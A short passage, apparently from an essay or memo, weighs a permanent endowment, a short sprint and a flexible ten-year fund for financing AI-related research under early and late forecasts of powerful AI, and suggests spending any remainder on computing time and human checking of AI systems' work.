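The permanent endowment is the worst choice if the early forecasts are right, because it would have spent only an eighth of its money by 2029. The sprint looks best in that case, but the field has so few researchers that much of the money could go to raising their pay. If the late forecasts are right, the sprint trains people who then lose their funding in 2030.

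A ten-year fund is a sound choice under both, provided that its trustees may spend the money faster. Suppose they spend £10 million in each of the first two years and then decide that powerful AI is close. They could spend £20 million a year for the next three years and still have nearly £14 million for a fourth. To keep that freedom, they should pay for each grant in full but make most of the early ones fairly short. They should reserve longer awards for doctoral students and a few researchers who can choose their own problems.

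If the trustees keep spending to £10 million a year and AI takes over the research at the end of 2029, the fund will still hold about £60 million. They could use it to buy computing time for the AI systems and pay people to check the systems' work.
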